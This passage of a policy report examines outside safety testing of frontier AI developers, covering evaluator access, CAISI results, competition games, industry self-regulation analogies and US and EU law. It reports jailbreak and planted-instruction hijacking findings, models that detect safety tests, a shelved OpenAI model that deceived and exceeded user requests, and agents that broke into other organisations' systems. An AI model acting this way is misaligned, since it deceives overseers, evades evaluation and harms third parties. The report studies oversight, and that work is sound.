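| Amazon | Yes | A METR pilot risk assessment, but no public evidence of a pre-release test | Not named | No public evidence |
| xAI | Yes | Agreement with CAISI | Not named | No public evidence |
| Mistral | No (July 2026) | No public evidence | Not named | No public evidence |
| DeepSeek | No (July 2026) | No public evidence | Not named | No public evidence |
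| Moonshot | No public evidence | British and US institutes tested Kimi K3 after its launch but before its weights were due out | Not named | No public evidence |
| Alibaba | No (July 2026) | No public evidence | Not named | No public evidence |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | No (July 2026) | Security partners tested GLM-5.3 before its weights came out | Not named | No public evidence |

An agreement with CAISI allows testing before release, but the public can't tell from the agreement which models CAISI has tested or what it found. A company marked "not named" may have taken part in METR's assessment and then left, because METR let companies leave without announcing it.

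### Companies that take part in little or nothing

Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have the emptiest rows in the table. They make few specific promises that an auditor could check, and outsiders can find a problem only after customers have started using the model. Developers that skip outside checks also put pressure on those that accept them.

The companies may have different reasons. Mistral is subject to European AI law, and its leaders play down the most extreme risks. A Chinese company would usually have to give an unreleased model to American or British evaluators, and the US government's own evaluators are responsible for assessing "adversary" systems. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Musk wants "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to join his scheme for rivals to test one another's models. Rubio-Licht expects that getting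 them to cooperate will be hard.

A published framework doesn't guarantee good practice. xAI has one, along with an agreement with CAISI, but the AI Safety Index gave it an F in July 2026. The index's panel found no procedure linking xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most detailed recent attempt to compare developers that work with evaluators with those that don't. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the results across the six areas.

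Anthropic scored highest with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Zhipu and Alibaba each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the three failing companies came from three different continents, so weak safety practice isn't limited to China. It isn't limited to small companies either, since even the leaders scored no better than D+ for their plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

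The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The institute can't verify their claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that keeps good practices secret. It leaves out investment in protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

The institute sent each company 35 questions to fill some of the gaps. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered for every earlier edition. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answers these questions. Another is whether it has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which a careful developer could reject in good faith.

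The panel used no fixed weights, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't tell whether a D means the experts agreed that a company was poor or disagreed sharply. Grading Chinese companies is also difficult because they work under national rules that American and European reviewers may not know well. The institute gave its panel a guide to those rules, and one of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. According to the report, the grades for Zhipu and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies.

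The index leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Moonshot. Moonshot's absence now matters most because its Kimi K3.1 Pro, released after the index, was the leading open-weight model in early December.

### Models that never leave the company

A company can work closely with outside testers and still have a powerful model that they never see. If it trains a model only to help its own researchers, it may never have to schedule a pre-release test, even if the model writes most of the company's code.

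A developer can lengthen this gap by holding back a model that seems dangerous. This protects the public from misuse, but the developer's staff may keep using the model in the meantime. Anthropic's pause on general releases of new advanced models could therefore delay outside testing, unless Anthropic gives evaluators separate access. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used within the company.

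METR's early 2026 assessment avoided this problem because it didn't depend on a release, but it covered only four named companies at one point in time. A model that one of them finished in April could have been in internal use for months without appearing in any public assessment. METR wants the whole industry to adopt regular assessments of internal AI use.

Embedded evaluators could close more of the gap in outside checks, but METR couldn't use Anthropic's unreleased models in the autumn, and Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models. No public evidence shows an evaluator working inside any of the other ten developers in the table.

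### Anyone can test an open-weight model, but nobody can recall it

Evaluators don't need permission or a contract to test an open-weight model, because the developer has published the weights. They can run the model on their own computers for as long as they like, look at its internal workings and publish whatever they find. The developer also can't quietly change the copy they are testing.

CAISI worked this way when it tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own servers. They reproduced some of Zhipu's published scores to make sure they had set the model up properly. They did not test Zhipu's online service, which might have behaved differently, especially in tests of safeguards and security.

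The results come too late to affect the release. As with gpt-oss, the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded or add safeguards to them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) calls the resulting risk "persistent and irreversible". It also describes real benefits of open weights, including privacy for users, low costs and safety research that requires access to the weights.

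Attackers can also train away the model's refusals, so CAISI treats its refusal tests as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

It is hard to warn everyone who uses an open-weight model. A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

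### What uninvited tests have found

In September 2025 CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models, covering three from DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

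Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model solved 40% of the tasks on one hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, but slightly beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. CAISI (2025) also found that the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the problem.

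Outside tests are particularly useful for checking a developer's own claims. According to figures DeepSeek published in spring 2026, its new V4 Pro performed about as well as American models that were two months old, but CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The two sets of results differed mainly because they came from different tests. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the best American model on well-known science and mathematics questions. But it scored only 44% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Private tests like this give a better idea of how a model will do on new work, but outsiders can't inspect PortBench, so they have to trust that CAISI made it fair.

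CAISI combined its benchmarks by treating models as students sitting the same exam. Its method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question. The chance of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. One score can hide a lot, though, as the mathematics and PortBench results show.

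Later models did better on security. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. It also refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. An evaluator who had used only the openly malicious requests would have thought the safeguards worked well. In a separate test by the nonprofit SaferAI, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks.

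The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own if someone directed it to and gave it network access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

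Testers who have a model's weights still face some of the usual problems. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, an outside group, found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when someone is evaluating them. Testing a downloaded model also can't reveal what the developer uses internally, how it decided to release the model or whether employees objected.

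### Is CAISI a fair judge of Chinese models?

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. When CAISI published its 2025 DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its tasks include ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Most readers would doubt the independence of an evaluation paid for by a company that described its rival this way, and the same doubt applies to CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek.

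Evaluation results also depend on which models are compared. CAISI's 2025 summary compared DeepSeek's open-weight models with American frontier models, most of them closed, and emphasised how often DeepSeek repeated Chinese government narratives. It listed no corresponding finding about American political bias. Comparing open-weight models with each other gives quite a different result, as Kimi K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks CAISI used.

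Another weakness of the Kimi K3 results is that they probably overstate the practical difference between Kimi K3 and American models for an ordinary attacker. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models that the institutes did not name. The institutes had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, which is a sensible way to compare abilities. But an ordinary attacker would get an American model with its filters on and a Kimi K3 whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks.

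Still, CAISI's measurements are more balanced than Lutnick's summary of them and deserve more trust. CAISI chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the results, and reported that the model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven tests. It also said that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. Britain's institute, which has less reason to promote American companies, likewise found that Chinese models were months behind at hacking.

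### What Chinese developers and institutes do themselves

Chinese developers have also made voluntary safety commitments, but outsiders have little evidence of how well they keep them. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but still hasn't published the framework it promised. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a separate set of commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance, including one to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

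China has its own evaluators. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a frontier risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025 and tested Chinese and American models against it. Such work gets much less attention abroad than CAISI's, so the table's empty cells may partly reflect gaps in English-language coverage.

Zhipu was one of two companies that did more in 2026 than their frameworks, or lack of them, would suggest. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. Two weeks is a short time for testing when releasing the weights can't be reversed, but the results could at least have changed the release.

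Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's "frank account" of measuring the model's ability to write working exploits and reducing it before releasing the weights. Few developers have published anything similar about an open-weight release. Reducing an ability protects better than training the model to refuse, because users can train refusals away, but only if further training doesn't restore the ability. Moonshot made its claims before anyone outside the company could download the model and check them.

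### How long does a gap in coverage matter?

A closed model's dangerous abilities eventually appear in models that anyone can download, so the delay shows how much time outside checks on the leading companies can provide. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

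Other estimates vary with what they measure:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026.
- Epoch AI (2026) found an average gap of four months in overall ability between January and May.
- UK AISI estimated four to seven months for hacking in the summer, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.
- CAISI estimated about eight months in overall ability for DeepSeek V4 in May.

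Open models tend to lag further behind closed ones on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Raschka's figure may therefore understate the gap on unfamiliar work. UK AISI also warns that its estimate can't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

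Even the longer estimates of how far downloadable models trail the best closed ones leave little time for outside checks. METR started work at Anthropic on 12 August and published its assessment 85 days later. If the lag were 93 days, a model as capable as the best closed one on 12 August would have been available to download about a week after the assessment came out. If the lag were eight months, it would have been available about five months after.

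Defenders can use that time to fix weaknesses with the help of the best closed models. But some of the abilities they need to prepare for are already in models that can be downloaded. In October, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

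## Why does competition weaken voluntary checks?

Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a developer that spends weeks on outside testing can lose much of its lead to a rival that doesn't. Competition can therefore discourage testing even if every company would prefer that they all test. A simple game with invented numbers illustrates this.

### A game between two companies

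Larkspur and a fictional rival, Kestrel, each choose between thorough outside testing of their next model and no outside testing. If both test, each gets a payoff of 3, which stands for profit, reputation and whatever else the company cares about. If neither tests, accidents damage trust in the whole industry and each gets 1. If only one tests, it loses customers to its faster rival and gets 0, while the rival gets 4. The table lists Larkspur's payoff first.

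| | Kestrel tests | Kestrel doesn't test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larkspur tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Larkspur doesn't test | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Kestrel tests, Larkspur gets 3 points by testing and 4 by not testing. If Kestrel doesn't test, Larkspur gets 0 by testing and 1 by not testing. Either way, Larkspur gets one point more by not testing, and the same is true for Kestrel. So neither tests, and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test wouldn't help, because each company would still gain by breaking it.

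The result changes if the payoff for being the only company not to test falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because some large customers refuse to buy untested models. If Kestrel tests, Larkspur now gets 3 by testing and only 2 by not testing. It is therefore stable for both companies to test, since neither can gain by stopping alone. But if Kestrel doesn't test, Larkspur still gets 1 by not testing and 0 by testing, so it is also stable for neither to test.

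Larkspur's choice now depends on how likely it thinks Kestrel is to test. If it puts that probability at *q*, testing is worth 3*q* on average, and not testing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Testing is worth more only if *q* is above one half. Larkspur might want everyone to test and still skip its own tests because it doubts Kestrel will test.

Suppose a third company, Marl, never tests. If Marl were Larkspur's only rival, Larkspur would get 0 by testing and 1 by not testing, so it would stop. If half of Larkspur's competition comes from Marl and half from Kestrel, which does test, Larkspur's average payoff is 1.5 whether or not it tests. Even a slight doubt that Kestrel will keep testing would then make Larkspur stop. Kestrel would then have two rivals that don't test, so it would stop too. Both could keep testing if Marl were a smaller competitor, so a company that refuses outside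 checks does the most damage when it sells to the same customers as the companies that accept them. The clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safety requirements in response to a less careful rival is based on similar reasoning.

The game leaves out a lot, including the fact that real companies release many models and can respond to what a rival did last time. Under the original payoffs, suppose Kestrel will test until Larkspur skips a test and then never test again. By skipping, Larkspur gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than the gain whenever *d* is above one third. Patient companies could therefore keep testing without an outside authority. But Kestrel can respond only if it finds out that Larkspur skipped a test, and a company that expects the next model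 to decide the whole race won't care much about later rounds.

A company can also shorten testing from months to days instead of skipping it, which is harder for a rival to notice. The game counts only what happens to the companies, so an accident that hurts other people affects the payoffs only if the developer loses sales, gets sued or suffers damage to its reputation.

### Will customers punish silence?

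According to a well-known economic argument, companies would accept checks anyway, because customers would assume the worst about any company that refused. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. As Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) summarise the result in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, market forces can lead companies to disclose everything voluntarily, as long as others can verify the information and disclosing it costs little.

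Suppose five developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can publish its true score or say nothing. If all stay silent, customers assume that each is average, a 3, so the developer with a 5 gains by publishing. The remaining four now average 2.5, so the developer with a 4 publishes too, followed by the developer with a 3 and then the one with a 2. Only the worst developer stays silent, and customers can infer that its score is 1.

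Jin and colleagues tested this on 324 people in a laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more for a higher guess and the second earned more for an accurate one. About 95% of players with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. Keeping quiet earned them more because the guessers were too trusting and tended to overestimate hidden numbers.

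In one version of the game, players switched roles and found out the true number after every round, and the guessers eventually learned to assume the worst. Switching roles without that feedback didn't have the same effect, even when the researchers later told players how often people had revealed each number.

AI companies' customers rarely get such feedback. They usually don't learn what an unpublished test showed, and a model with a dangerous but rare flaw may work well for years. Jin and colleagues also point out that most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to, even when the city sends them a scorecard to display. Diners understand hygiene much better than most people understand AI evaluations.

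Safety claims are also hard to verify because companies redact important evidence and evaluators have no common pass mark. A good score on an easy test can therefore look as reassuring as a good score on a hard one. Disclosure may also reveal trade secrets, which gives a company with a dangerous model an excuse to stay silent.

The argument also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses why a company may keep quiet when it is unsure what its audience wants. For example, a high score for finding software flaws might please an investor but alarm a regulator.

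Finally, customers have to know that a company refused, but a company could leave METR's early 2026 assessment without them finding out. The AI Safety Index names the companies that ignore its questions, but four of the nine still didn't answer, so they evidently didn't expect being named to hurt them much.

### The chemical industry's promise

The American chemical industry tried voluntary standards without outside checks, and researchers measured the results. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It included more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own pollution targets and reported on their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach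 as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants had reported to the government, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They then calculated whether each plant emitted more or less than expected for its size and type of product.

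The researchers found no evidence that joining the programme made companies improve faster. In their simplest comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between companies, though that test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

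Large, well-known companies were more likely to be members, probably because they suffer most when the public blames a whole industry. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that membership could act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike to outsiders.

Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, still fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved at least as fast as members, so anyone who looked only at members might have wrongly credited Responsible Care. Similarly, if AI models from companies that accept outside testing become safer, the testing may be responsible, but so may better training methods that every developer uses.

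Later studies of the programme's early years also found poor results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants and adjusted statistically for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They found that members' plants had higher emissions than other plants, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) confirmed this.

The association eventually required outside certification and introduced a way to discipline members. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that these changes seem to have helped and that his own research with Lenox contributed to them. Preliminary results from Vidovic and colleagues are mixed. After certification began in 2005, emissions from members' plants fell relative to those from other plants, but the rate at which members' emissions were falling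 didn't change significantly.

Responsible Care resembles the Frontier Model Forum, which also publishes good practices and doesn't inspect its members. But the law required chemical plants to report their emissions whether or not they joined Responsible Care. AI developers publish no comparable record of harm, so a study like this one would be very hard to do on them.

### Why peer review worked better for nuclear power

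American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sends experts, many of them from other operators, to inspect each plant. According to INPO's own account in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, these visits take place about every two years and end with a score from 1 to 5. The operator's chief executive hears the results in person. If an operator won't fix a problem, INPO can go to the operator's board and eventually suspend the operator's membership.

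INPO has no legal authority over the operators, so it relies heavily on embarrassment. According to Claims Journal (2010), chief executives must attend a meeting about the plant evaluations and answer for any of their plants that perform poorly. The head of one power company said he always knew what was happening at his two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units.

INPO also costs far more than voluntary guidelines. It has an annual budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and about 375 staff, including some on loan from the industry. It expected operators to lend another 650 experts for short visits in 2025. The specialised AI evaluators had perhaps a few hundred staff between them in early 2026.

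The operators keep INPO's evaluations secret from the public, which probably makes staff more candid. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, has access to them. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the NRC's inspectors had to read INPO's reports and check whether operators had told the regulator about any serious safety problem. The inspectors couldn't base regulatory action on the reports, and the NRC continued its own inspections. King and Lenox note that INPO twice shared its assessment of an operator with the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

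Peer review can still weaken public oversight. The NRC reduced one kind of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. GAO also found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC didn't issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In those cases, the public might not have known about the danger.

It is hard to say how much of the industry's improvement INPO caused. Operators report far fewer unplanned shutdowns than in the past, but every American nuclear plant takes part in INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also regulated the operators the whole time. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, considered INPO highly successful but called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

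Nuclear operators had less to gain from skipping checks than AI developers do. Regulation limited competition between them when the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began, so a careless operator couldn't easily take another's customers. Each also had a lot to lose from a rival's accident. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes operators' support for INPO to their recognition that what one of them does affects them all. INPO says its members have continued to share safety information even where they now compete, so competition doesn't necessarily destroy such a system once it exists. But AI developers would have to build one while already competing, and without a regulator that licenses their models.

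### Shorter tests and missing documents

The clearest evidence that competition has reduced AI testing comes from OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that staff and outside groups had only days to assess OpenAI's latest models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

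Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. It also cites an earlier report that OpenAI sent invitations to GPT-4o's 2024 launch party before its safety team had run the tests. "We basically failed at the process," a source said.

Some of the reduction may be harmless. Companies can automate tests that people once ran by hand, and a team that has already tested several models doesn't have to start from scratch. But the sources said the testing had also become less thorough. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework, the version that contains the clause about rivals.

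These accounts come mostly from anonymous sources and describe one company in 2024 and 2025. Some outside assessments have since run longer, including METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. But these assessments don't delay a particular release, so they put less pressure on a company's schedule than a long test before launch would.

Missing safety documents are easier to confirm than rushed tests, but harder to attribute to competition. As of July 2026, Mistral and Zhipu hadn't published the safety frameworks they had promised. Writing a framework doesn't by itself delay a release, and most of their competitors had published one. However, the commitments in a framework could slow later releases, and a company that never makes them can't be caught breaking them.

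### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception in the model. The model would also go beyond what users had asked for without checking first.

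Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra hurt OpenAI commercially. People had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had to announce the decision the day before DevDay, its developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Jackson also notes that investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems, which is a reason to doubt that the announcement was a publicity stunt.

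A company that always followed the simple game would have released the model. OpenAI didn't, perhaps partly because these faults would have hurt its own customers. A business doesn't want an agent that lies about its work or does things nobody asked for. Competition gives a developer good reason to fix such faults, but much less reason to fix a flaw that helps one user in a million attack somebody else. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after its agents broke into other organisations' systems.

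OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests. The decision is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up a release for safety, but weak evidence of whether companies will let outsiders do the testing. On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Outsiders can reasonably ask what standard OpenAI uses for releases and how much worse the shelved model was.

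Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that no private company should make it. Anthropic might take advantage of the delay, and Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have strong incentives to rush out models to catch up. The public also hears when a company cancels a model, but not when it releases one after a borderline result.

### Why companies take part anyway

Several frontier developers have let outsiders evaluate them though no law required it, so they must expect to gain something. The chemical industry's experience suggests that reputation is part of the reason. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the best-known names in AI, and they would suffer if the public turned against the whole industry. A less visible developer can benefit from the trust these companies build without paying for any testing.

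Customers can push companies toward more checking or less. A bank or hospital may want independent evidence before it lets an AI agent into its systems. But the people who threatened to leave OpenAI in September were complaining about a delay, and they could switch to a competitor.

Employees may have more influence, because companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a lot about safety. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may have contributed to Amodei's promise to host outside evaluators, though the company faced other pressures that week.

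Insurers could make testing worthwhile by charging companies more if they refuse it. In the nuclear industry, INPO gives its evaluation reports to the operators' collective insurer, which checks them for problems that might affect whether it can insure a plant. An AI insurer would have more trouble setting a price because it would have little record of past losses and the worst accidents haven't happened.

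Fear of lawsuits can lead a company to join a voluntary programme for legal protection rather than safety. King and Lenox point out that after an accident, a member can argue that it followed accepted practice and so wasn't negligent. Joining can therefore benefit a company even if the programme's checks are weak. The company may even prefer weak checks, since thorough ones produce more written warnings that could be used against it in court.

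Companies also want to influence the rules they expect governments to write. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry polices itself. Rubio-Licht reports that the essay prompted the talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about creating such a body. A company that helps design the tests can make sure they are practical, but it can also steer them towards things it already does well.

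OpenAI has gone further by supporting a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would require leading developers to accept embedded evaluators. Although OpenAI set narrow limits on its own evaluators, supporting the bill makes sense in the game because a company that already pays for outside testing is better off if its rivals have to pay for it too.

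## What do governments already require or test?

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The main American laws on frontier AI require large developers to publish a safety policy and report serious incidents. The European Union goes further and expects developers of the most powerful models to bring in outside evaluators, with two exceptions. In June 2026 the US government used export controls, not an AI law, to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

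The table sorts the main measures by what each can make a company do. It leaves out Illinois's audit requirement, which doesn't start until 2028.

| Measure | Publish a policy | Report incidents | Admit an outside evaluator | Delay or withdraw a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Partly; the full framework goes to the regulator | Yes | Yes under the code, with exceptions | Yes, the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
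| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| June 2026 executive order | No | No | Invites companies to give the government access | No |
| US export controls | No | No | No | Yes, in effect |
| White House accord | No | No | Companies promise to, but nobody can enforce it | No |

### Publishing a policy and reporting incidents

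California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework, explain any significant change to it within 30 days, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework.

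SB 53 gives a company's framework legal force, but the company still writes it. The law requires the framework to cover several subjects, including how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, without setting a minimum for that use. Larkspur, the fictional company, could write that it consults outside experts "where appropriate", and the attorney general would struggle to show later that it had violated its framework. The report on each new model must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a company can apparently report that they weren't involved at all.

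SB 53 doesn't require an audit. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could at least compare the two versions.

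Under California's SB 53, companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so it isn't clear that SB 53 alone would have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

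The law covers models that a company uses only internally. About every three months, a large developer has to send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of AI. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that apply to internal deployment, but the summaries aren't public.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 and also doesn't require an audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments the following year brought it closer to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

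### When Europe expects an outside evaluator

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The article doesn't require them to use outside testers.

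The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests.

The first of two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The new model must do no better than the old one on relevant quick benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that would make it riskier. This means an outside team doesn't have to repeat its tests every time Larkspur releases a cheaper version of Larkspur 3. But Larkspur makes the comparison itself, and quick benchmarks can miss a new ability.

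The second exception applies if the developer looks for a qualified evaluator early and can't find one. The code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. So few people specialise in this work that a company could plausibly use this exception in good faith. But a company that wanted to avoid outside evaluators could also set demanding conditions and wait for the call to expire.

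After release, a signatory must also give independent evaluators free access to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning. It promises not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find, if they follow certain rules on disclosure and avoiding harm. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed, though the company still chooses who gets access.

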